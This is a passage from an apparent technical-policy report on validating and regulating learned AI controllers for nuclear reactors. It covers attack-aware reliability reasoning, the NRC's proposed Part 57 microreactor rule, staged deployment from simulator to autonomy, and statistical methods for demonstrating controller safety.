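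The most thorough option is offline operation, in which the controller, its model and its fallback all run inside the plant with no outside connection. Engineers can still train the model elsewhere and monitor it through data sent one way, out of the plant. Offline operation gives up the savings from a central control room, and urgent corrections take longer to reach the plant. A compromise is to allow a connection but design the plant so that it can always run safely, or shut down in an orderly way, without one. But anyone who can block the link can then choose when the plant changes mode, which is a further reason not to trip the reactor every time the link fails.

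### Why an attack is not a random fault

Most of the reliability figures used so far assume that faults occur regardless of their consequences, but an attacker might wait until a backup is under repair. Suppose a backup system is out of service for maintenance 1 per cent of the time. About one in a hundred random faults in the main system will occur during maintenance, so the backup reduces the risk from random faults a hundredfold. An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule can strike while the backup is out of service, when it does not reduce the risk at all.

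The same problem affects the multiplication of failure probabilities for Sizewell B's two systems, because a person who could interfere with both could deliberately cause a common-cause failure. Two systems that share a supplier, a maintenance laptop or an engineer's password may fail independently when parts wear out but not when an intruder attacks. Sizewell B's second system is a good defence against intruders because it has no software to alter remotely, although that may not have been its designers' main concern.

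Attacks also undermine failure probabilities estimated from tests. A claimed failure probability of 0.001 is an average over the demands that the plant is likely to meet. If an attacker can reliably create a demand that the system gets wrong, the relevant probability is 1. More random tests make such a demand harder to find, but they don't limit the consequences once an attacker has found one.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, ten attempts a year give a 1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, while 1,000 give a 63 per cent chance. AI tools could therefore raise the risk without enabling any new kind of attack, because attackers could make more attempts with the same effort. The calculation overstates the risk where every attempt meets the same effective barrier, such as a one-way link, because repeated attempts do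 not weaken it. Defenders can also use such tools to look for weaknesses first. But a safety case that relies on attacks being rare, or on attackers lacking expertise in plant equipment, could become outdated even if nothing at the plant changes.

Arguments from physical limits hold up much better because they don't require anyone to estimate how likely a bad command is. The rod in Purdue's test was probably too weak to make power rise quickly, whether the command came from a good controller, a broken one or an intruder. Gearing that limits how fast a motor can drive a rod also works regardless of where the command comes from.

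A supervisory limit in software lies between a physical limit and a probability. The MIT inequality would check an intruder's command like any other. But if the limit runs on the same computer as the learned controller, one intruder may be able to change both. The limit therefore needs its own computer and its own measurements, and nobody should be able to change its settings over the network. These requirements are easier to meet for a one-line rule that may not change for years than for a model that its owner wants to retrain every few months.

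## What regulators advise and what the proposed United States microreactor rule would allow

Most of what nuclear regulators have published about AI in control is advice. In their 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators put AI control of a reactor among the hardest uses to justify. In 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, a licensing rule for microreactors and other reactors whose worst accident would expose the public to little radiation. The rule would let a company apply to run a reactor remotely or without operators. Whether this would relax the 2024 advice depends largely on whether a small possible release of radiation justifies asking for less evidence about the controller.

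### Four regions of AI use

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC place each AI use in one of four regions on a chart whose axes are the AI's autonomy and the significance of its failure.

| | People can check the output before anything acts on it | The AI acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety or security** | Region three, such as tools that help design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

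A learned controller that moves a power reactor's control rods belongs in region four, because nobody could check each command within a reasonable time. An owner could move it to region three by having operators approve every command, though the operators might not keep up. The owner could also argue that the controller belongs in region two because a failure would do no serious harm, and Part 57 makes this argument important.

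Engineers could still disagree about where a system belongs on the chart, because it has no numbers. The regulators write that it does not address how to quantify the risk, and they don't define the difference between a minor effect on safety and a serious one. One engineer might put the rod in Purdue's test in region two because the rod is weak, while another might choose region four because the rod changes the power of a working reactor.

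For uses of AI that no standard covers, the regulators suggest starting from the closest existing standards. Their example is an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. The owner would collect the standards on control rooms, software and equipment classification, and note where the AI doesn't fit them. The owner would then have to cover each gap with conventional equipment or with further methods that show how the AI could fail.

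The regulators also advise using the simplest technology that does the job, and they accept that AI may be the wrong choice. This advice counts against learned power controllers, since simpler PID controllers already hold power steady. The regulators are more open to AI where it clearly reduces another danger. For example, if a machine handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box, workers receive a smaller dose, and that benefit may far outweigh a small risk of damage to the box.

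The paper is not binding, and it opens with a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three agencies. If one agency accepts an AI system, the others can still refuse it.

### Gaps in the NRC's existing guides

In June 2023 the NRC began to check whether its rules were adequate for AI. Its report, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clarification.

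Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, gives the number of guides with potential gaps as 71, or at most 14 per cent of those examined. The gaps fall into eight categories:

- manual actions that a guide implies
- special computations
- test programmes before and during first operation that may omit AI
- habitability when a plant runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
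- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- miscellaneous matters, including training and human factors

Several of these matter for a learned controller. A guide with an implied manual action relies on a person to do something, such as compare two instruments, without requiring it. If a network replaces that person, the plant can follow the guide fully and still lose the check. A start-up programme written for conventional equipment may test the rods, drives and detectors but not the model that commands them. The 14 per cent is therefore a poor measure of the problem, since one guide on critical software could affect every command a controller issues.

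The Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the assessment, made six recommendations. It proposed new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and computations and predictions. It also suggested studying other federal agencies and running a pilot programme. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models.

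The recommendation on rare events is to test systematically, because random tests aren't enough. The 48-hour simulator study ran each controller for 48,000 hours in total. If a simulator produced faults at their real rates, a fault that occurs once a century would have only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in that time, so testers have to insert such faults deliberately.

Fail-safe equipment goes to a safe state when it fails. Control rods that drop when they lose power are the standard example. A controller that sends wrong commands is harder to make fail-safe, because it is still running, so nothing triggers the safe state. The institute sensibly paired fail-safe design with detection, but the Argonne experiments show how unreliable detection can be.

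By September 2025 an NRC working group had compared nine ways to respond. It favoured various kinds of report and staff guidance, or one general guide on AI. The four options it put last were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking. The group wanted to begin with specific topics such as online monitoring and cybersecurity.

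This is a reasonable order for an agency that sees many more applications for monitoring than for control. But it probably leaves closed-loop control until late. Dennis concedes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers cannot easily tell whether an application is complete. At the 2024 workshop, companies asked for regulatory "sandboxes" in which they and the NRC could work through AI in safety-related uses. A sandbox could help make up for the missing guidance if the NRC published what it learned about failures as well as successes.

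The NRC web page on the subject, last reviewed in November 2026, lists no newer guide for companies that want to use AI in a plant. It describes work with French and German organisations on language software for analysing event reports. The page now mostly uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the agency used to say "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same work, including the 2024 paper and the gap assessment, and doesn't mean the NRC is considering more capable machines.

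### What Part 57 would require

The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 1 May, would create a licensing route for small reactors built in large numbers. The NRC designed its older rules for large water-cooled reactors. The agency hopes to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application, if construction and any hearings go smoothly. Power Magazine calls the proposal and the agency's new Office of Advanced Reactors together the biggest shift in American nuclear regulation in a generation.

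Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late November 2026, so the provisions below could change. A May 2025 executive order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rule, but no final version seems to have appeared by then. When the NRC released a different rule in October, it still described what Part 57 would do "if finalized".

To qualify, a design has to meet a dose limit and a fuel limit. In an accident, the most exposed member of the public outside the site must receive no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The corresponding figure for large reactors is 25 rem over two hours. Applicants can choose between two methods of showing that they meet the limit:

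- The maximum hypothetical accident assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however unlikely. The analysis is simple, but the assumed release may require a larger site.
- The maximum credible accident leaves out events that the applicant shows to be unrealistic. It takes more analysis and can justify a smaller site, with fewer components subject to the stricter safety requirements.

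The reactor may also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium combined. The large water-cooled reactors that the NRC examined held between about 70 and 154 tonnes. The agency added this limit because even a large reactor could meet a dose limit if its site were big enough. Less fuel also generally means less decay heat and less material to release. But mass is only a rough guide to heat. A 9-tonne core running at 50 megawatts produces about 3 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown, while a core of the same mass running at 250 megawatts produces about 15. The NRC has asked whether a limit based on heating would be better.

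Designs also need six attributes. Four are retention of fission products, shielding, control of routine releases, and security by design, which means building protection into the plant where possible. The other two, reactivity control and heat removal, matter most for a controller. For reactivity control, the reactor must be able to shut down quickly and stay shut down, and its power must tend to fall as its temperature rises. For heat removal, passive systems, which work without pumps or outside power, must be able to cool the reactor.

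### Remote and autonomous operation

The proposed definition of autonomous operation doesn't obviously cover a reactor run by AI. It refers to operational and safety functions that the plant performs "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input". A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation fits this definition. A reactor that depends on a learned controller to adjust its rods every second doesn't seem to, because the controller is itself an active control system. In the 2024 paper, autonomy instead means the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance.

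A developer could use evidence for one kind of autonomy, passive behaviour or AI control, to support the other. A test in which a reactor shuts itself down after losing power provides good evidence about its physics, but almost none about whether a neural network will choose the right rod position during normal operation. Part 57 would also let applicants redefine many of its terms if their safety analysis justified it. A definition that distinguished passive behaviour from AI control would make this confusion less likely.

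Remote operation means commanding the reactor from outside the site, while remote monitoring means only observing its data from there. The control room could also be off site. Applicants would have to describe the design features for any of these arrangements. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists remote and autonomous operation among the subjects the agency requested comments on.

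The NRC expects operators to have a smaller role at microreactors than at large plants. It would adjust the requirements for their number, training and qualifications, and would allow general licences for them. It doesn't expect to station a full-time inspector at microreactors. A company could design its own fitness-for-duty programme, which covers matters such as drug and alcohol testing, if no operator action would be needed to keep the dose from an accident within 1 rem, or if no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above that limit.

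The condition about credible errors would also be a useful test for a learned controller. If software can replace an operator, a reviewer can reasonably ask whether a credible error by that software could push the dose above 1 rem.

The proposed shutdown provisions are more reassuring. Safe shutdown means reaching the stable conditions in the plant's technical specifications after a design basis accident (one the plant must be designed to withstand), with both outside and emergency power lost. A computer that needs either supply therefore can't be relied on for safe shutdown. This favours rods that fall by gravity and cooling by natural circulation, which work whatever the controller is doing.

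The NRC proposes a "consequence-based approach" to cybersecurity and would require applicants to describe their programme. Such an approach generally means protecting each computer system according to the harm an intruder could do through it. A controller linked to a distant control room would therefore need strong protection if a false command could cause a serious accident, but might need much less if the applicant had shown that no command could cause one.

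The amount of evidence the NRC asks for may depend on whether an applicant classifies the controller as safety-related. The quality assurance programme in a Part 57 application would cover the design and testing of safety-related equipment, and applicants could choose an industry programme instead of the NRC's criteria for power plants. If separate equipment performs every safety function, an applicant could argue that the controller falls outside that programme. Conventional plants apply the same reasoning to ordinary control equipment, but engineers already know roughly how that equipment fails.

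### Does a small possible release justify less validation?

Before the NRC wrote the rule, several stakeholders urged it to license low-consequence microreactors much as it licenses research reactors, arguing that this would match the requirements to the actual risk. The same reasoning would extend to a controller. If the worst release the reactor can physically produce gives nobody outside the site more than 1 rem, no rod command can cause a higher dose there. Whether the reactor meets the limit would then not depend on the controller's failure probability, which nobody can yet estimate well.

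This argument is good if its first step is true. Like the case for Purdue's small auxiliary rod, it rests on a physical limit, and it still holds after retraining because new weights don't change the fuel or the rods. But the first step is true only if the assumed accident is at least as bad as anything the controller could cause.

The accident an applicant analyzes as the "maximum" may not be the worst one a faulty controller could cause. Research reactors have often met such dose tests by assuming that a single fuel element breaks open, but a controller might be able to damage more than one. Suppose an applicant assumes damage to 2 per cent of the fuel and calculates a dose of 0.4 rem at the boundary, where the limit is 1 rem. If wrong commands could damage 10 per cent, the dose would be about 2 rem. The NRC's description of the dose analysis includes a single failure of safety-related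 equipment, but a faulty controller could send wrong commands to several rods and pumps at once.

Negative feedback limits the damage, but its size matters as well as its sign. If reactivity falls by α for each degree that the core warms, then adding reactivity ρ slowly raises the temperature by about

ΔT = ρ/α

before power levels off. With α at 0.00005 per degree Celsius, adding 0.003 of reactivity warms the core by 60 degrees, which many designs could tolerate. Adding 0.02 warms it by 400 degrees, which might damage some of them. A reactor meant to run for years without refuelling needs a lot of spare reactivity at first, and its rods or similar devices hold this down. A controller that could withdraw them all could therefore add far more than Purdue's auxiliary rod. If it did so quickly, power could surge before the feedback took full effect.

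The developer can answer this by calculating, and where possible testing, the effects of the worst commands the controller could send, such as withdrawing every rod at full speed while stopping the pumps. If the dose stayed below 1 rem even when the protection system failed to act, the argument would hold. Gearing that slows the rods, or mechanical stops that limit their travel, would make this easier to show.

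An applicant who leaves the simultaneous withdrawal of every control rod out of the maximum credible accident has to show that it isn't credible. Engineers can point to years of failure records for conventional equipment. For a learned controller, they would need a defensible estimate of how often it commands such a withdrawal, which makes it harder to argue that a small release removes the need for this evidence. They could avoid needing the estimate by having separate hardware block the command.

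#### Hostile commands

Part 57 would not require companies to protect their reactors specifically against attacks by enemies of the United States. This exclusion copies a provision that already applies to other reactors. Applicants would still need physical security and cybersecurity programmes. But the exclusion could cover attacks by a foreign state, which could be the attacker most able to take over a controller.

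A second difficulty is that one error in the dose analysis could weaken both safety and security. An owner who wrongly concludes from the analysis that no command can cause a serious release may validate the controller less thoroughly and protect it less against intruders. Reviewers should therefore check the effect of the worst possible commands before accepting less validation or weaker protection.

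#### Repeated trips and shared faults

A dose limit for one accident doesn't limit how often accidents happen. In the earlier example, a controller causes ten demands a year on a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands. If 1,000 microreactors used that controller, there would be an average of one unprotected event a year among them. If the controller caused 0.5 demands a year at each reactor, there would be one every 20 years. Strong feedback might make most of these events harmless, but the owner would need to show that it does so for the specific demands the controller creates.

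Reactor trips can also cause harm without releasing any radiation. The NRC mentions remote communities, military bases and disaster relief as possible uses for microreactors, especially where there is no dependable grid. If a trip cuts off a village's only source of heat in January, the village has a serious problem even if the reactor shut down perfectly. Residents would probably consider this a safety problem, though the owner might count it as poor availability.

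A fault shared by a fleet is even harder to address because doses from several reactors can add up. If ten reactors on one site failed together and each gave a dose of 0.9 rem, each would meet the limit, but someone near all of them could receive about 9 rem. Part 57 would require applicants to specify how many reactors a site may have and to consider hazards that one reactor creates for another. That analysis should include shared software and training data as well as fires or construction accidents.

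Reactors at different sites wouldn't add to the same person's dose, but they could still fail together. Standardisation is central to the proposal. Once the NRC grants a design "generic finality", later applicants can rely on the issues the NRC has already resolved. The holder of a manufacturing licence could obtain approval for a change, and under certain conditions the owners of its reactors could then adopt it without separate licence amendments. A correction could reach hundreds of reactors quickly this way, but so could a faulty update, unless the owners installed it at a few sites first.

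The small-consequence argument can therefore justify less evidence on only one point, the controller's contribution to the maximum public dose. On the regulators' chart, this could move a controller from region four to region two. But an AI use in region two can still strain a protection system, as in the regulators' turbine maintenance example. The owner still needs evidence about how often the controller causes trips and about faults that many reactors would share.

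The NRC modelled much of Part 57 on research reactors, and their licensing supports this narrower reading. MIT's licence, for example, requires a safety analysis of each experimental controller even with the supervisory limit in place.

### The states' objections

In *Comments of Attorneys General* (June 2026), the attorneys general of New Mexico, California and other states asked the NRC to reconsider. They accept that new reactors need new licensing routes and praise the agency for encouraging innovation. But they call many of the designs "largely untested and experimental", and say that residents would be the first to deal with any release. They object most strongly to letting applicants choose their own definitions, quality programmes and design standards, which they say would leave few objective benchmarks for judging whether a design is safe.

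They want the NRC to set technical parameters for each type of fuel and reactor, and to slow down if it doesn't know enough to set them. They complain that it hasn't studied how Part 57 would interact with seven other major regulatory changes. In a draft analysis, the NRC estimates that Part 57 would save industry and the agency between $3.8 billion and $11.8 billion, depending on how it discounts future savings. The states object that the analysis left out their costs.

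The states' demand for parameters by fuel type is only partly convincing, because reactors with the same fuel can have very different rods and cooling systems. Detailed rules might also soon be out of date. The NRC's draft *Guidelines for Preparing and Reviewing Applications Under 10 CFR Part 57* (2026) could supply some common expectations without fixing them in law. But the states' point about benchmarks is strong for control software, because one applicant could call a controller validated after a week in a simulator and another after a year on a reactor.

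The reactors' possible locations also help explain the states' position. According to NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a construction permit could cover many sites or a large area, including places within population centres. The 1 rem criterion limits the dose to the most exposed person, but not the number of people who receive a smaller dose.

### Evidence from government demonstration reactors

The rule the NRC released in October 2026 could supply some of the missing operating experience. The Department of Energy and the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, can authorise demonstration reactors without an NRC commercial licence. The rule lets a company cite such an authorisation when it applies for a commercial licence for a design that has been shown to work safely. It adds this option to the existing rules for commercial reactors, and Part 57 contains a similar provision.

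Applicants still have to show how the earlier work meets each NRC requirement. They must also address changes in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the original safety case. Reviewers should count retraining a learned controller as a design change. A new site may matter just as much, since running at steady power in the Idaho desert provides little evidence of how well a controller would follow the demand of an isolated town.

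The length of the demonstration also limits the claims it can support. If a controller runs for six months without causing a demand on the protection system, the formula used earlier gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about six demands a year, twelve times the rate assumed for a good conventional controller. The same six months could be excellent evidence that the passive cooling works, because engineers can test it directly by switching off the pumps. A company should therefore say which claim each piece of data supports.

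FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the rule drew nearly 140 separate comments. Supporters, including the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, described the traditional licensing routes as slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule could weaken independent civilian review, partly because some military data might be secret. They also pointed out that the Departments of Energy and Defense may accept different risks from those allowed at commercial plants. In response, the NRC added wording confirming that its safety standards remain the same and said it would still conduct its own reviews.

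Developers have a fair point that repeating a good test only because another agency supervised the first one wastes time. But independent review requires people who can judge the evidence, and the NRC is losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". A reviewer who has never assessed a learned controller could easily mistake a long, uneventful demonstration for a demanding test.

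The NRC has also issued guidance on using the new option. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the guidance took effect on 23 November and is voluntary. It directs applicants to the NRC requirements they must meet in selected areas.

### Advice and law elsewhere

International bodies have mostly offered advice as well. The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI in the nuclear industry describes considerations for its member states but doesn't bind them. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised benchmark exercises in which teams compare machine learning models on the same data. In one exercise, the teams predict the heat flux at which steam begins to insulate fuel from its cooling water. This helps to show which models predict heat flux well, but not whether they can control a reactor.

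Two general AI laws come closer to binding rules. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Once the duties for such systems take effect, they will include risk management, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. But the Act's preamble describes these safety components as systems that protect infrastructure and are not necessary for it to function. An AI monitor that warns of a dangerous condition would fit that description, but a learned controller that a reactor needs in order to run might not, even though its failure could do more harm.

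South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists the safe management and operation of nuclear facilities among its "high-impact" uses of AI. Companies that provide AI for these uses must plan for its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, keep records and arrange for people to supervise it. The Act sets no limit on a reactor controller's failure rate, so the nuclear regulator would still have to decide how much testing is enough. The supervision requirement could also be hard to meet at a reactor designed to run without operators.

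## Staged deployment from simulator to autonomous control

Laws and regulatory guidance don't specify how an owner should move a learned controller from a simulator to a working reactor. The usual proposal is staged deployment, in which the controller gains authority in steps and engineers must gather evidence at each step before moving to the next. This limits the harm an unproven controller can do while engineers learn about it, but some steps provide less evidence than they seem to.

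### Published proposals and a combined sequence

The IAEA describes two deployment practices. In parallel deployment, better known as shadow operation, the AI runs beside the accepted system, which stays in control. In gradual deployment, the owner increases the AI's autonomy in steps. The agency presents both practices as expert opinion, not as a consensus of its member states. Its only example of observed benefits is AI-assisted ultrasonic inspection, which does not involve controlling a reactor.

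Ibrahim and Lim's road map starts earlier, with the simulator. The next step is to run the controller on industrial control hardware connected to a simulated plant, and to introduce sensor dropouts and sticking valves. Later items include a supervisor that can switch to a conventional controller, drills with operators, and independent audits.

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (2025), Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald define five levels from manual control to full autonomy. They argue that moving to the higher levels depends on making the handover between machine and operator acceptably safe, and they leave full autonomy out of their analysis. They cite a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, when staff did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual rod control and power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

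*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes a mathematical case for staging by studying how the safe record of a small fleet of self-driving cars can justify a larger one. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) gives a rule for withdrawing autonomy from robots. A safe controller takes over when calculated confidence in safety drops below a threshold, and the learning controller resumes once confidence recovers. A reactor owner should probably have a person find out why confidence dropped before the learning controller resumes.

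The sequence below is a synthesis, and none of these proposals contains all of it. A dagger (†) marks an entry based on a published proposal. The other entries are inferences from the reactor tests, simulator studies and takeover experiments described earlier.

| Stage | New evidence | Remaining hazard | Advance when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulator with injected faults | Behaviour in thousands of random runs, and with failed sensors and stuck valves† | The simulator may be wrong | One frozen version passes every fixed test†, and its failure rate in random runs is below a preset limit | Plant data contradict the simulator |
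| 2. Real control hardware connected to a simulator | Effects of real delays and equipment quirks† | The reactor's response is still simulated | Commands arrive on time, and the timer that detects a stalled computer never acts† | Hardware or timing changes |
| 3. Shadow operation | Behaviour on real readings, and staff experience with the system† | The plant never responds to the commands | Engineers can explain every large disagreement with the existing controller over a full fuel cycle | Readings drift outside the training range |
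| 4. Advice to operators | How crews treat good and bad advice | Crews stop checking | Crews catch a preset share of wrong advice in simulator drills | That share falls in later drills |
| 5. Closed loop with limited rod authority | How the reactor responds to the commands | Extra trips, and unknown behaviour outside a narrow range | The controller has run long enough without a dangerous command and needs few overrides | The plant exceeds a safety margin, the automation fails or conditions leave the design range† |
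| 6. Supervised control over the full range | Performance in large power changes and as fuel ages | A late or incomplete handover† | Handover risk is acceptably low†, and each operating condition has enough clean hours | As in stage 5, or the controller requests a takeover† |
| 7. Autonomy | Performance with no operator ready to step in | One fault affecting a whole fleet | The fleet grows only as fast as its safe record justifies† | Confidence in safety falls below a preset level†, so a conventional controller takes over or the reactor shuts down |

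The daggers refer to Ibrahim and Lim in the first two stages, the IAEA in the third, and Mascherona and colleagues in the fifth and sixth. In the last stage, they refer to both Bishop and colleagues and the robotics paper.

Some controllers need a different sequence. Operators cannot approve a rod command every second, so the fourth stage suits only slow decisions, such as a boron change or a new power target. A fast rod controller would have to go straight from shadow operation to controlling a weak rod, as in the Purdue test. The second stage is slow because real hardware runs in real time. Repeating the simulator study's 1,000 runs of 48 hours each for a single controller would take five and a half years on one hardware rig.

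### What shadow operation cannot show

In shadow operation, a learned controller reads live plant data and calculates commands, which engineers compare with those of the existing controller. This tests it on real noise, drifting detectors and missing readings. The IAEA notes that a disagreement can also reveal a shortcoming in existing practice. It writes that failures at this stage would have no consequences. That is true as long as the learned controller has no path to the equipment, not even one that staff have overlooked, as they did at Hatch.

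In shadow mode, the existing controller runs the plant throughout, so power stays near its target whatever the learned controller proposes. Suppose the learned controller is designed to remove half of any power error each second but uses readings that are 3.5 seconds old. The correction rate multiplied by the delay is 1.75, above the limit of about 1.57 given earlier, so this controller would cause growing swings in power if it ran a reactor. Its shadow record would still look fine, because the existing controller keeps the errors small and the learned controller's proposed corrections are also small and usually in the right direction.

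The 48-hour simulator study found such a gap. Its networks closely matched the optimiser's commands, which is roughly what a shadow test measures, but broke the limit in some runs when they were used for control. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that a reactor controller is correct only if its actions have safe physical consequences over time, however plausible each output looks.

Engineers can try to calculate what would have happened if the plant had followed the AI's commands. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a similar problem with safety monitors in cars. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, that does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct the drive without the braking, and the answer depends on their model. In a shadow test, engineers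 have to reconstruct the cases in which the two controllers disagree. Those cases are the most informative, and using a simulator to reconstruct them brings its errors back into the evidence.

Even this reconstruction requires detailed records of the inputs, software version and operating conditions. Salako and Muhammad find that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when analysts try to use them cautiously. In a reactor, a log that only counts disagreements would record an unnecessary rod insertion, which reduces power output, the same way as an unnecessary withdrawal.

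Records from shadow operation also contain few rare events. A fault that occurs at a plant once every 50 years on average has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a year of shadow operation.

### How many hours, and how many reactors

From the fifth stage on, the owner can count dangerous commands, meaning those that would break a safety limit if nothing blocked them. Under the formula from the Sizewell B case, the owner needs about 30,000 hours (3.0/0.0001) without a dangerous command to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 an hour. That is 3.4 years of continuous operation for one reactor. Showing a rate below 0.00001 an hour would take 34 years.

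The easier target is not very strict. A controller that barely met it, at 0.0001 dangerous commands an hour, would issue about 0.9 a year. The harder target allows about one every 11 years.

A controller also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is half the target of 0.0001, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 hours without a dangerous command. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74 per cent. If one dangerous command occurs and the owner leaves the controller unchanged, the required total rises to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years.

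Ten identical reactors would collect 30,000 hours in about four months and 300,000 hours in 3.4 years, but pooling their hours assumes that they are similar enough to count as one population. Suppose nine almost never receive a dangerous command, while the tenth has a slightly different rod drive and receives 0.0005 an hour. The average across all ten is 0.00005 an hour, which meets the target, although the tenth reactor's rate is five times the target. A pooled test of 30,000 hours would have a 22 per cent chance of recording no dangerous commands.

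Four months also cover only part of a fuel cycle. If ten reactors start together with fresh fuel, their pooled hours provide no evidence about old fuel. Those hours also aren't independent if one grid disturbance affects all ten reactors. Pooling puts an unproven controller in ten reactors at once, so a shared fault could appear in several of them before anyone had learned from the first. Owners could reduce these problems by staggering the start dates and choosing reactors at different points in the fuel cycle.

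Pooling can't make the strictest targets practical to demonstrate. Strigini (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles of test driving to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a fatality rate of about one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

### Adding evidence from simulated faults

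Testers can make better use of their time by including difficult situations more often than a plant would meet them. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out when such a stress test supports a claim about real operation. If situation i makes up a share tᵢ of all demands and the system fails on a fraction qᵢ of them, its overall failure probability is

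t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ.

Suppose a controller mishandles 1 in 10,000 ordinary power changes and 1 in 100 sensor faults, and sensor faults make up 1 per cent of demands in the plant. Its failure probability in the plant is about 0.0002. If sensor faults make up half of the tests, its failure probability in testing is about 0.005, which is 25 times as high. A controller shown to meet a failure-probability limit in these tests should therefore meet it in the plant with a margin.

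The argument assumes that simulated sensor faults resemble real ones and that engineers know which situations are hardest for the controller. The second assumption is doubtful for learned controllers. The language model that Lee and colleagues tested failed only on small power changes, which most engineers would have considered easy. A stress test of only large changes would have caught none of these failures. Testers therefore also need random runs, partly to find out which situations are hard for the controller.

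### Conservative Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods combine an operating record with what assessors had reason to believe beforehand. The ordinary version requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which assessors can rarely justify. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues have developed a conservative version that requires only one or two statements about the rate and uses the least favourable distribution that fits them.

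Suppose assessors have a probability θ that a controller's rate of dangerous commands is no higher than ε, and they want to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding limit p. In the least favourable distribution, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p otherwise. After T hours without a dangerous command, the odds that the claim is true are at least

[θ/(1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)T).

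A probability of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to 1. Suppose p is 0.0001 an hour and ε is a hundredth of that. If θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and T is about 7,500 hours, or ten months instead of 3.4 years. Bishop and colleagues report a similar saving for cars, from 275 million miles to 69 million, given 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. But if θ is 0.5, T for the reactor is about 29,700 hours and the saving almost disappears.

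The benefit therefore depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. For a trained network, it would come mostly from simulator results, without the code analysis that supported the claim for Sizewell B. In an example from Strigini (2025), assessors are 90 per cent sure that the chance of a mishap is one in ten million, but it is one in a hundred if they are wrong. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the 10 per cent doubt. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong assessments made before operation can be.

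#### Deciding one year at a time

Because of this doubt, Bishop and colleagues ask only how likely a mishap is over a limited future period. They call the period for which this risk stays acceptable the confidence horizon, which lengthens as safe experience accumulates.

If assessors are 90 per cent sure that a controller will never issue a dangerous command, but do not know how often it would if they are wrong, they have to allow for a risk of up to 10 per cent in the first year. After a year without a dangerous command, the risk for the second year is at most 2.6 per cent. The worst case is a controller that issues about 0.7 dangerous commands a year, since a much worse one would probably have issued one already and a much better one would probably not issue one in the second year. If the owner installed the same controller in ten reactors for that second year, the risk of a dangerous command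 somewhere in the fleet could reach 7.3 per cent. An owner could use such figures to decide how fast to expand, but few assessors could justify the initial 90 per cent for a neural network.

The least favourable distribution here differs from the one used for the long-run rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a cautious assumption for one question can be optimistic for another.

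#### When the tests or the conditions change

These calculations also assume that hours or tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that when assessors doubt independence, conservative confidence can rise, peak and then fall towards zero, even though no test ever fails. This can happen because a very long clean run may indicate that the tests were almost copies of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that clean tests can't reduce confidence in this way if assessors have some confidence that the system contains no faults. It gives the example of a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70 per cent sure is fault-free. That level of confidence may be reasonable for a very simple system, but it would be hard to defend for a large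 network.

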